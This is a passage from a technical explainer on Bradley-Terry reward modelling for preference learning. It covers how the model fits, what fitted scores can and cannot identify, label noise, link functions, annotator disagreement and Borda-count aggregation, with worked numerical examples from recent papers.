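| A over C | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The model's predicted wins do add up to each response's actual total, as they must at the best fit. A won 15 comparisons, and the model predicts 6.8 wins against B and 8.2 against C. The totals for B and C, 10 and 5, also match, so checking only the totals would reveal no error.

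Thirty comparisons are too few to reject the Bradley-Terry model here. If the model were true, chance would produce a mismatch at least this large about 13% of the time. If the shares were the same after a hundred comparisons per pair, chance would no longer plausibly explain the mismatch, but the fitted probabilities would still be 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82.

### What the fit recovers

Statisticians usually assume that true scores exist and study how quickly the estimates approach them. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the comparisons instead. For each pair of responses to a prompt, it takes the share of their comparisons that the first response wins. It calls these shares the conditional preference distribution. In the example above, they are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7. The shares exist whether or not the responses have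 scores, and minimizing the loss fits the model's probabilities to these shares.

The distribution has Bradley-Terry form if one can give each response a positive strength so that the odds for every pair equal the ratio of the two strengths. The paper gives one way of collecting data that guarantees this form, which is to draw the winner and the loser independently of each other for each prompt. The score of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is then

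*r*(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*₊(*y* | *x*) / *p*₋(*y* | *x*)]

where *p*₊ is the probability of drawing *y* as the winner and *p*₋ the probability of drawing it as the loser. If A makes up 30% of winners and 10% of losers, its score is ln 3, or 1.10. If B makes up 20% of each, its score is zero. The model gives A over B a probability of 0.75. This agrees with a direct count, since A wins and B loses with probability 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06, while the reverse has probability 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02.

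Some developers collect data this way, taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one, without an annotator judging any responses. A response's score then measures how much more likely the strong model is than the weak model to write it, and 0.75 is the probability that A came from the strong model, given that one response came from each model. The Bradley-Terry formula is exactly right for such data, although the scores needn't measure anyone's preferences.

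Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence between winning and losing responses as a diagnostic for the Bradley-Terry model. If a developer makes each winning response by editing the losing one, the two are strongly dependent, and the model may be wrong for the data. Dependence is only a warning sign, because winners and losers are generally dependent even when annotators follow Bradley-Terry exactly and judge random pairs. A strong loser tends to have lost to an even stronger winner. The theorem requires only that some way of drawing winners and losers independently would give the same conditional preference distribution.

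Their main theorem covers data that don't have Bradley-Terry form. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a predicted probability *q* is from a true probability *p*:

*p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

The divergence is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry loss on unlimited data equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between the conditional preference distribution and the model's choice probabilities. The average weights each pair by how often it appears in the data, so pairs that annotators never compare have no influence on the fit. Minimising the loss therefore finds the set of Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the preference distribution, which mathematicians call a projection.

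The weights can matter a lot. The table keeps the shares from the three-response example at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 and changes only how often annotators compare each pair.

| Comparisons of A–B, B–C and A–C | Fitted A over B | Fitted B over C | Fitted A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| 10, 10 and 1,000 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 1,000, 1,000 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

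The fitted probability for A over C ranges from 0.70 to 0.94, though annotators choose A over C equally often in all three rows. When the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, its output for a pair depends partly on which other pairs the developer sent to annotators. For a correct model, the weights affect only the precision of the estimates.

More data doesn't remove this kind of error. In a simulation with 16 items, Pukdee and colleagues trained networks on choices that had Bradley-Terry form and on altered choices that did not but had the same projection. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores came close to the projection in both cases, with typical errors of 0.10 for the Bradley-Terry choices and 0.07 for the altered ones. Between 128 and 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the choice probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the Bradley-Terry choices, but only from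 10.2 to 6.6 for the altered ones. A developer who saw the scores settle could not have inferred that the probabilities were right.

### One judgement per pair

Chatbot leaderboards suit the classical form of the model, which gives each item its own score, because they don't have to predict scores for chatbots that nobody has tried. Sun, Shen and Ton give the example of Chatbot Arena and cite 2024 data in which people had made over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, so each had taken part in more than 26,000 on average. Essay marking by comparison works with far fewer judgements. Jayasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of 101 datasets which found that about ten comparisons per essay were generally enough for reliable scores.

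In a typical reward-model dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, so *N* responses give *N*/2 comparisons. Sun, Shen and Ton note that estimating *N* separate scores from random pairs takes on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons. If each response had its own score, maximum likelihood would make the score difference in every pair infinite, because one response won the pair's only comparison.

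A neural network avoids this by computing the score from features of the prompt and response. Suppose annotators see one pair of answers for each of 100 different questions. In each pair, only one answer cites a source, and the annotators choose that answer 73 times. Let the score be a weight *w* if the answer cites a source and zero if it doesn't. The best fit sets σ(*w*) to 0.73, which makes *w* about 0.99. The model then predicts the same 0.73 probability for a new pair of this kind, even though annotators judged each earlier pair only once. Statisticians have computed scores from features since at least 1973, when Springall made the score a weighted sum of an item's features. With a weighted sum, the model is a logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome, on the differences between the two items' features.

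The estimate depends on which pairs the model treats as alike. Suppose half of the 100 questions were medical, and annotators chose the cited answer in 48 of these 50 pairs but in only 25 of the other 50. A model that ignores the subject gives a probability of 0.73 for every question, while one that includes it gives 0.96 for medical questions and 0.50 for the rest. All three numbers are correct frequencies, each for a different group of pairs. A network learns its own grouping during training, and nobody writes it down. If the network is flexible enough to treat every pair as unique, it can fit each label separately and push the probability of each chosen answer towards 1, as happens with one win out of one. Penalties and early stopping help to prevent this.

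Sun, Shen and Ton prove that sharing information in this way can work in principle. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of the response's embedding, the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text. They also assume that choice probabilities close to 0 or 1 are rare, that the network has a suitable size and structure, and that training comes close to the lowest possible loss. Under these conditions, the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with a cap on the logarithm, approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows. Without the cap, one confident wrong prediction could make the divergence infinite. As the divergence approaches zero, the score differences approach the true ones for most pairs, though the scores can all be too high or too low by the same constant.

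The theorem shows that the method converges, but the speed it guarantees is very slow for large embeddings. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the depth of the network, the bound shrinks in proportion to

*n*^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + *d*))

where *n* is the number of comparisons, β measures the smoothness of the reward, α measures how rare extreme probabilities are, and *d* here is the number of dimensions in the embedding. If β is 2 and α is 1, halving the bound takes four times as much data with 4 dimensions and about 67 million times as much with 100. Language models commonly use thousands of dimensions. If reward models learn accurate probabilities from realistic amounts of data, it must be because rewards have a simpler structure than the theorem assumes.

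A small error in a probability can also produce a large error in a score. Moving a choice probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the score difference by 0.04, whereas moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. Sun, Shen and Ton therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. Large gaps make it harder to learn how much better one response is, but easier to learn which one is better. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) obtains a sharper bound when preferences are clear, and in simulations Pukdee and colleagues found that networks ordered responses more accurately when the true scores were further apart.

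The choice of pairs also affects how well a model works on new prompts. Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of connectivity that is low if two score functions can nearly agree on all the training pairs but disagree widely on the test responses. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions and answers. Two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to the test data, and models trained on them ordered 74% and 75% of test pairs correctly. SHP had the highest connectivity, and the model trained on it reached 78%. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82%. Four datasets are too few to establish a rule, and the test labels came from another reward model.

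Developers could also ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts. In experiments by Sun, Shen and Ton, reward models trained on such comparisons chose better responses than those trained on pairs from the same prompt. The gain was largest when the responses to each prompt were similar in quality. But the experiments used an existing reward model instead of human annotators, and that model scores every answer on one scale. A person might find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a good legal summary.

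### Soft labels

So far each comparison has had a winner and a loser. A soft label replaces this with a number *q* between 0 and 1, and the loss for the pair becomes

−*q* log σ(*d*) − (1 − *q*) log(1 − σ(*d*))

where *d* is again the first item's score minus the second's. With *q* equal to 1 or 0 this is the ordinary loss. Its derivative with respect to *d* is σ(*d*) − *q*, the predicted probability minus the label, so the loss for a single pair is lowest when the two are equal. A label of 0.8 gives a score difference of 1.39, exactly as 8 wins in 10 do. A tie can enter as 0.5, which draws the two scores together.

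The loss is computed the same way whatever the label means. A label of 0.8 could record that eight annotators out of ten chose A, that one annotator felt 80% sure of A, or that a developer decided to represent "slightly better" by 0.8. Depending on the case, the model learns to predict a share of votes, a degree of confidence or a developer's convention, and a reader cannot tell which from the fitted scores.

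Developers also use soft labels to prevent extreme scores. In label smoothing, they replace every 1 with a number such as 0.95 and every 0 with 0.05. Ten wins out of ten then give a finite score difference of ln 19, or about 2.94.

### The chance of a random answer

Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by changing the choice model rather than the labels. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, as if by tossing a coin. Half of the random answers go to each side, so the probability that the person's recorded answer is A becomes

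0.9 σ(*d*) + 0.05

This probability stays between 0.05 and 0.95, however large the score difference. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model implies that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the difference grows, but a person can press the wrong button on an easy pair as well as a hard one.

The random-answer term greatly reduces the influence of such a mistake. Suppose A's score is 5 higher than B's and the annotator records B by accident. Under the ordinary loss, this label pushes the score difference down with a gradient of magnitude 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. With the random-answer term, the magnitude is 0.11.

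Label smoothing and the random-answer term both use the number 0.95 here, but they have opposite effects on the scores.

| Method | Score difference from 8 wins in 10 | Score difference from 10 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 1.39 | no finite difference |
| Labels smoothed to 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.21 | 2.94 |
| 10% random answers | 1.61 | no finite difference |

Smoothing shrinks the score difference because it moves every label towards 0.5, whereas the random-answer term enlarges it. If one answer in ten is random and A wins 8 comparisons in 10, then A wins five times out of six when the person is paying attention, which gives a score difference of ln 5, or 1.61. The term limits the predicted probability but not the score difference, so if A wins all ten comparisons, the fit still needs a penalty or early stopping.

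A model with this term gives two probabilities for each pair. If the score difference is 3, the person chooses A with probability 0.95 when she isn't answering at random, and her recorded answer is A with probability 0.91 overall. Applying the plain logistic function to the model's scores gives the first probability, but only the second can be checked directly against the labels in the dataset.

The 10% figure is an assumption, and a wrong figure distorts the size of the score differences more than the order of the scores. In simulations with moderate noise, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the outcomes with random choices and found little effect on the accuracy of the ranking. The same replacement would lower a choice probability from 0.8 to 0.71, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would then estimate a score difference of 0.90 instead of 1.39.

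## What a fitted score determines

Even if the Bradley-Terry model were correct and a developer had enough comparisons to know every choice probability exactly, she could not work out a unique score for each response, because many different sets of scores give the same probabilities. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value, so the scores of a reward model are only partly identifiable.

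### One free constant for each prompt

Adding a constant *c* to the scores of both A and B leaves the choice probability unchanged, because the probability depends only on the difference between the scores, and (s_A + *c*) − (s_B + *c*) = s_A − s_B. Pukdee and colleagues note that the score function is therefore unique only up to a constant. When annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant.

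Within a prompt, the probabilities determine the scores up to an added constant. Suppose two sets of scores, s and t, give the same probability for every pair. The logistic function always increases, so equal probabilities imply equal differences, and t_A − t_B = s_A − s_B. Rearranging gives t_A − s_A = t_B − s_B, so t differs from s by the same amount for every response. This argument requires a chain of comparisons linking the responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D, but no chain of comparisons links the two pairs, a different constant can be added to each pair's scores.

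Suppose two soup recipes have scores of 3 and 1, and two summaries of a contract have scores of 0 and −1. The better recipe scores 3 points higher than the better summary. If we add 10 to both summaries' scores, the worse summary scores 6 points higher than the better recipe, but the probability of choosing the better option in each pair is still 0.88 for the recipes and 0.73 for the summaries. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that labellers' answers averaged zero, which adds the same constant to every score and so doesn't change the differences between prompts.

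A neural network gives every response a score, so it ranks recipes against summaries even if no annotator has compared them. For example, a model might add *w* to the score if an answer cites a source and *v* if the question is medical. Both answers in a training pair concern the same question, so *v* cancels from the score difference and its gradient is zero. Training leaves *v* at its starting value, or shrinks it to zero if there is a penalty on large weights. Whether a cited medical answer outranks a cited cooking answer depends only on *v*, about which the annotators provided no evidence.

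Larger networks tend to give similar scores to similar texts instead of having a separate weight for each subject, so training on one prompt also moves the scores for others. The score differences they give between prompts are guesses based on this smoothness. The convergence theorem of Sun, Shen and Ton does not justify these guesses, because it averages the error over pairs drawn in the same way as the training pairs. If the two texts in each pair always share a prompt, the theorem covers only differences within a prompt.

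Sun, Shen and Ton also try an ordinary classifier as the reward model. It takes one response at a time and predicts whether that response won its comparison. They use the classifier's log odds as the score, so zero means that the response is as likely to win as to lose against the rivals it meets. But if the rivals answer the same prompt, a good answer among equally good ones and a bad answer among equally bad ones should both score zero.

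### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators could supply the missing evidence by comparing responses to different prompts. If they choose the better recipe over the better summary 73% of the time, the recipe's score is 1 higher, which fixes the scores of all four responses relative to one another. Unless a network shares information between prompts, linking 10,000 prompts this way requires at least 9,999 such pairs, each compared enough times to estimate a frequency.

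A second argument for comparing responses to different prompts is that the better response is easier to recognise. Sun, Shen and Ton prove that two such responses are, on average, at least as far apart in utility as two responses to the same prompt. Suppose the noise scale is 1 and the utilities of responses to each prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Annotators then choose the better of two random responses to the same prompt about 73% of the time. If the average utility also varies between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1, they choose the better of two responses to different prompts about 78% of the time.

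The theorem assumes that annotators compare responses as reliably across prompts as within one, which experiments with simulated annotators cannot test. It is also unclear whether an annotator should judge which response better satisfies its own prompt or which is more valuable to the person who receives it. A perfect answer to a trivial question might win on the first criterion and lose on the second, so the constants depend on the instructions. One compromise is to compare answers to similar questions as well as identical ones, as Yin and colleagues did in 2024, according to Sun, Shen and Ton.

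### The noise scale as the unit

Even if the constants were known, the unit of the scores would be undetermined. A Bradley-Terry fit has no separate term for the noise scale, so the score difference it estimates is the difference in utility divided by the noise scale. Only this ratio affects the choice probabilities, so no set of choices can separate the utility difference from the noise scale.

Suppose A's utility is 2 higher than B's. Careful annotators with a noise scale of 1 choose A with probability 0.88, which gives a fitted score difference of 2. Hurried annotators with a noise scale of 2 choose A with probability 0.73, which gives a fitted score difference of 1. The utility difference is the same in both cases, but the fitted difference is half as large when the annotators are hurried.

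Economists face the same problem when they infer what commuters value from their choices between driving and taking the train. They often use the logit model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to several options and computes each option's score from features such as time and cost. Nathan Kallus's *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* credits Daniel McFadden with introducing the model in 1974 as a tool for estimating preferences. Suppose that in one city each extra minute lowers the score by 0.10 and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.50, while in another city the figures are 0.05 and 0.25. Commuters in the second city may care half as much about both time and money, or they may care just as much but be influenced twice as much by things the economist hasn't measured.

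The noise scale cancels in a ratio, so economists can still conclude that a minute is worth 20 cents in both cities. For the same reason, if every comparison has the same noise scale and the reward model is otherwise correct, a score difference of 2 within that model represents twice the utility difference of a score difference of 1.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. Suppose two groups of annotators judge the same three pairs, and the fitted score differences are 2, 1 and 0.5 for one group and 1, 0.5 and 0.25 for the other. The constant factor of two suggests that the groups agree on the relative sizes of the gaps. But the second group could have noisier judgement or weaker preferences, and either could produce the same choices. If the factor varied from pair to pair, a single change of unit could not explain the difference between the groups.

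The unit can also vary within a dataset. If hurried annotators judged all the medical questions and careful ones judged all the cooking questions, equal improvements would produce score differences twice as large for cooking. Penalties and early stopping also affect the size of scores, so scores from two reward models may differ in size for that reason too. A developer can rescale both models' scores to have the same spread on a shared set of responses. In an experiment with one reward model, Kallus rescales the scores so that their differences have a variance of 1. Rescaling makes scores easier to compare, but the equal spread is a convention and doesn't show that the preferences are equally strong.

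The unit also affects training. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best policy generates each response with probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. Changing the unit therefore changes these probabilities, although adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not. For example, if responses A, B and C start out equally likely and have scores of 2, 1 and −1, the best policy with τ = 1 generates A with probability 0.71. If more careful annotators had doubled the scores without A being any better, that probability would be 0.88.

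Kallus points out that this problem disappears if the developer limits how far the policy may move instead of fixing τ. Doubling every score then has no effect on the best policy. The problem remains if the unit varies between prompts, because the policy would use more of its limited movement on the prompts that careful annotators had judged.

### Different gaps from the same frequencies

The sizes of the gaps also depend on the link function. The table shows the score differences that three links assign to the same choice frequencies. Under the linear link, the choice probability is 0.5 plus the score difference, capped at 1.

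| Share choosing the first item | Logistic link | Normal link | Linear link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.33 | 0.49 |
| Ratio of the largest gap to the smallest | 11.3 | 9.2 | 4.9 |

Because the columns use different units, only ratios of gaps can be compared across them. The gap behind a 99% share is 11 times the gap behind a 60% share under the logistic link, but about five times under the linear one. The better item and the larger gap are the same under all three links.

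If the three frequencies come from unconnected pairs, every link fits them perfectly, so the data give no reason to prefer one. Connected pairs can test a link because the gaps along a chain must add up. If 80% choose A over B and 80% choose B over C, the linear link predicts that everyone chooses A over C, while the logistic link predicts that 94% do. With exact probabilities for enough responses, this requirement can determine the relative sizes of the gaps without an assumed link, but real datasets are far from providing them.

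### Which ambiguities change the best policy

Sometimes this ambiguity is harmless because every reward function that fits the comparisons leads to the same behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) works out when this happens for an agent that takes a sequence of steps and receives a reward for each. The paper assumes unlimited comparisons, logistic noise with a known scale, and a person who judges by total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

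If the person can compare any two fragments of behaviour, including a single step against an empty fragment, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step, with no free additive constant. An empty fragment has a total reward of zero, so a step's reward equals the log odds of preferring that step to the empty fragment, multiplied by the noise scale.

Comparisons of only complete runs determine less, because they cannot show which step deserved the credit. Suppose each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, and an agent picks up a key and then opens a door. It receives 0 for the key and 10 for the door, a total of 9. We could instead give it 9 for picking up the key and subtract 10 from the reward for its next step, so that opening the door earns 0. The total is still 9, and a run in which the agent takes the key and wanders off also keeps its old total.

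Potential shaping is the general form of this change. We choose any number Φ for each state and add γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount, 0.9 in the example. In the discounted total, the term each step adds for its next state cancels the term the following step subtracts. Only −Φ(starting state) remains, since the final term is zero or shrinks towards zero. If Φ has the same value in every starting state, all totals shift by the same amount and no choice probability changes. The average total of every policy also shifts by that amount, so their ranking stays the same.

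For a chatbot, the starting state is the prompt. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between runs with different starting states, so Φ must be the same in all of those states. If annotators compare only runs that start in the same state, Φ can differ between starting states, which again gives each prompt its own free constant. This constant doesn't affect which response to a prompt is best. An unknown noise scale would multiply the reward by an unknown positive factor, which also doesn't change the best policy when there is no penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

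The comparisons also do not determine the reward for any step the agent cannot reach. This has no effect while the environment stays the same. But if a developer moves the agent to an environment where it can reach new states, the learned reward in those states comes from the network's smoothness, as it does for prompts that nobody has linked.

Comparisons reveal less about the rewards when the person's choices have no noise. If the person always chooses the option with the higher total reward, the comparisons give only an order, which may not determine the best policy when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A gamble with equal chances of 0 and 3 averages 1.5, so it is better than a certain 1. If we change the 3 to 1.5, the order stays the same, but the gamble averages only 0.75, so the certain 1 is now better.

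Noisy choices can reveal more than perfect ones, because the frequency of mistakes indicates how much better one option is than the other. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. A developer who assumes the wrong form will still get cardinal scores, but their spacing will result partly from that assumption.

### Learning without a known link

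Kallus avoids that assumption by letting the link be any increasing function. He assumes that the choice probability depends only on the difference in reward, and that the same link applies to every pair. The constant for each prompt cancels from the difference, and the unknown link absorbs the unit. What remains to be learned is the reward up to a constant for each prompt and one overall unit, which is enough to find the best policy for a given limit on movement. He develops three methods that train the policy directly:

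- The first fits the best increasing curve from score differences to choices, adjusts the policy to improve the fit, and repeats the two steps.
- The second estimates the curve by averaging the choices made at similar score differences. It doesn't require the curve to increase, so it can learn the scores upside down, and the developer has to check afterwards that higher scores go with more wins.
- The third takes two comparisons at a time. It counts an error if the scores contradict both choices, or if they contradict one by a wider margin than they support the other. This uses the sizes of the gaps as well as the order within each pair.

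The second method performed best in the simulation described earlier. The first did less well, but changes in the link hardly affected it. The third got worse as the link changed, because its practical version replaces the count of errors with a logistic loss.

Kallus also tested the methods on a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, with two responses to each of 5,000 prompts. An existing reward model supplied the true rewards, and he simulated the choices. DPO again deteriorated as the link moved away from the logistic, and the new methods deteriorated less. The third new method was the most stable, while the other two gave noisy results. He ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively. The results show that a developer doesn't need to know the link when the same link applies to every pair, but they don't show that human choices meet this condition.

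If the noise varies from pair to pair, the choices generally reveal only which response is better. Suppose annotators choose A over B with a probability *p* above one half. For any positive gap *g* between the two responses' scores, a noise scale of *g* divided by ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) reproduces *p* exactly. So if each pair has its own noise scale, any scores that put the responses in the right order can fit every choice frequency. Kallus notes that training on order alone can still be useful, but that the learned reward may lead to a different policy than the true reward would.

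Whitfill and Slocum's two examples, the spelling error and the dangerous medical advice, show that the same choices can fit very different gaps. If 99% of annotators choose the better response in each pair, a single logistic link assigns both pairs a gap of 4.6. With separate noise scales, the same choices also fit a gap of 0.1 for the spelling error, with a noise scale of 0.02, and a gap of 10 for the medical advice, with a noise scale of 2.2.

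## Choice probability: one person's choices or a population's votes

The noise scale measures how much judgements vary, but not whether they vary within each annotator or between annotators. A choice probability of 0.73 can therefore describe how often one annotator chooses A when asked repeatedly, or the share of annotators who choose A. Developers usually assume the second meaning, often without realising it, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025).

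Annotators presumably differ in their preferences and also choose inconsistently as individuals. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) models both by giving each user separate utilities and Bradley-Terry noise. The share of users who choose A is then an average of logistic functions, one per user. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model can't represent such a mixture in general, even though the model is right for each person.

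### What a second label would reveal

Suppose a thousand annotators each compare A and B once, and 730 choose A. The table shows three populations that would produce this result and how often two labels for the pair would conflict in each.

| Population | Labels from two annotators conflict | Two labels from one annotator conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 73% of the time | 39% | 39% |
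| 73% always choose A and 27% always choose B | 39% | 0% |
| 46% always choose A and 54% have no preference and pick at random | 39% | 27% |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no test based on single, anonymous labels can reliably distinguish such populations. Collecting more labels from different people gives a more precise estimate of the 73% but doesn't explain it. Developers usually collect only one label per pair, so they can't observe the 73% at all.

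A second label from the same annotator does help. Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and let τ be the variance, across annotators, of each annotator's average answer. Saravanan and colleagues call τ persistent disagreement and show that

(conflict rate between annotators) − (conflict rate within annotators) = τ/2

In the table, τ/2 is 0 in the first row, 0.39 in the second and 0.12 in the third. Because the formula is a difference, a developer can average it over many pairs. If each of 500 pairs had two labels from one annotator and one from another, the dataset-wide gap would have a standard error of roughly three percentage points.

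Repeats can't distinguish the first row from a case in which every annotator had no preference on 54% of occasions and chose A on the rest, because the conflict rates would be identical. Only an option to answer "no preference" would reveal the difference. The formula assumes that an annotator's two answers are independent given her stable tastes. If she remembers her first answer and repeats it, the formula will overstate persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data that met their assumptions.

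Even one person's choices can vary for more than one reason. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, use a model in which a person's ranking is consistent on each occasion but changes between occasions. If she is equally likely to hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, she chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. Three people who each held a different one of these rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote, so the difficulties of combining several people's preferences can also arise within one person.

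### How often annotators agree

The InstructGPT team's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but this rate depends on the instructions as well as people's tastes. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images, three experts judged each pair. After the researchers improved the instructions, partly by telling annotators to focus on major errors and omissions, the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Any choice probability fitted to such labels therefore describes choices made under particular instructions. It also depends on who chooses. In *TaP* (2025), language models acting as annotators agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, substantially more than people did on the same sample.

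There is little recent data on how often people repeat their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer was written with access to personal information about the participant. Ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". These rates count a switch to "about the same" as a change.

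If we ignore those ties, a person who picks her more frequent answer with probability *p* gives the same answer twice with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. By this rough calculation, a single person's choices could be about as random as those of a Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 1.39, but 75 comparisons by ten people are too few to establish a general rate.

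This figure should not be subtracted from the InstructGPT one, because both rates have to come from the same pairs and the two groups judged different material. The InstructGPT labellers disagreed with one another 27% of the time, while these participants contradicted themselves 32% of the time, so the formula would give a negative τ, which is impossible for a variance. The memory study could not measure disagreement between people, since each participant judged answers written for her.

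*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports both how consistent annotators were with themselves and how much they agreed with each other, though they rated how similar two responses were, not which was better. When annotators rated a pair again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, no rating changed by more than one point on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators was modest, with a Krippendorff's α of 0.37 for overall similarity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. This suggests that people differed in stable ways, but the two measures are too different to subtract one from the other.

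Few preference datasets would allow such a calculation. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each of 10,461 pairs, and finds large disagreement between the two groups on individual items. It tried to use two other well-known datasets but could not, because in one no two people judged the same item, and the other contains only averaged ratings without annotators' identities.

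Annotators can disagree consistently for reasons other than taste. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as lapses of attention and unclear guidelines, from disagreement inherent in a subjective task. An annotator who has misread the guidelines will make the same mistake every time, so her error would look like persistent disagreement in repeated labels.

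### When votes and average utility conflict

Suppose 60% of people prefer A by 1 unit of utility, 40% prefer B by 10 units, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer. A wins 60% of comparisons, so its fitted score is higher than B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1, or 3.4. A policy trained to maximise the score would produce A, leaving the majority slightly better off and the minority much worse off than if it had produced B.

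If individual choices are noisy, the vote share contains some information about the strength of people's preferences, because people who barely prefer A will sometimes choose B, while those who strongly prefer B will rarely choose A. The table repeats the calculation with Bradley-Terry noise in each person's choices. A negative score difference favours B.

| Noise scale of each person | Share choosing A | Fitted score difference |
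|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.25 | 59% | 0.36 |
| 1 | 44% | −0.25 |
| 10 | 42% | −0.31 |

With a noise scale of 1, the fit favours B but greatly understates the average difference. With a noise scale of 10, multiplying the fitted difference by the noise scale gives −3.1, close to the true −3.4. The logistic function is almost straight near zero, so when noise is large relative to everyone's preferences, averaging the probabilities is nearly the same as averaging the utilities. The curve is flatter where preferences are strong relative to the noise, so with a noise scale of 1, a preference of 10 units affects the average probability little more than one of 5.

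The figure of 3.4 also depends on the assumption that a unit of utility is worth the same to everyone, because it adds one person's utility to another's. Choices can't confirm this. If nobody ever changes her answer, dividing the minority's utilities by 10 leaves every choice the same, but average utility then favours A by 0.2. Noisy choices would determine each person's utilities relative to her own noise scale, but treating all noise scales as equal would give decisive people more weight than hesitant ones. Gölz and colleagues make utilities comparable in their model by assuming that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same noise scale.

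The objection is weaker when one group clearly has more at stake. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most people would be willing to compare a wealthy student's mild annoyance with a poor student's lost chance of affording college, even without an exact way to weigh one against the other.

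Shirali and colleagues give a technical reason for choosing the average over other ways of combining people's rewards. Comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant. Adding 100 to one person's rewards can change which response is best for the worst-off person, but it doesn't change the ranking by average reward. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums (with or without an added constant) rank responses the same way after such shifts. Giving everyone equal weight still requires measuring their rewards in a common unit.

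### Fitted scores and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't an input to the reward model. An annotator's identity is hidden context, as are her mood and the instructions she received. They prove that fitting Bradley-Terry scores to such data ranks responses by their Borda count, after a voting rule of that name. The Borda count of a response *a* is its average probability of being chosen:

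BC(*a*) = (1/*m*) Σ *p*(*a*, *b*)

Here *m* is the number of responses, *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share of choices that favour *a* over *b*, and the sum runs over all *b*. One response scores higher than another exactly when its Borda count is higher.

This follows from the rule that, at the best fit, each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If A's score is higher than B's, A has a higher predicted probability of winning against any given opponent. If all pairs also appear equally often, A has more predicted wins than B, and therefore more actual wins.

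The Borda ranking can contradict a majority. Suppose we add a response C to the 60/40 example. The 60% rank the responses A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the vote against each of the others. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. The best-fitting scores now put B above A by 0.31 and give A a probability of 0.42 of being chosen over B, although the same 60% of people still prefer A to B. This probability matches neither any person's choice probability nor the population's vote share, because no single set of scores can reproduce all three vote shares.

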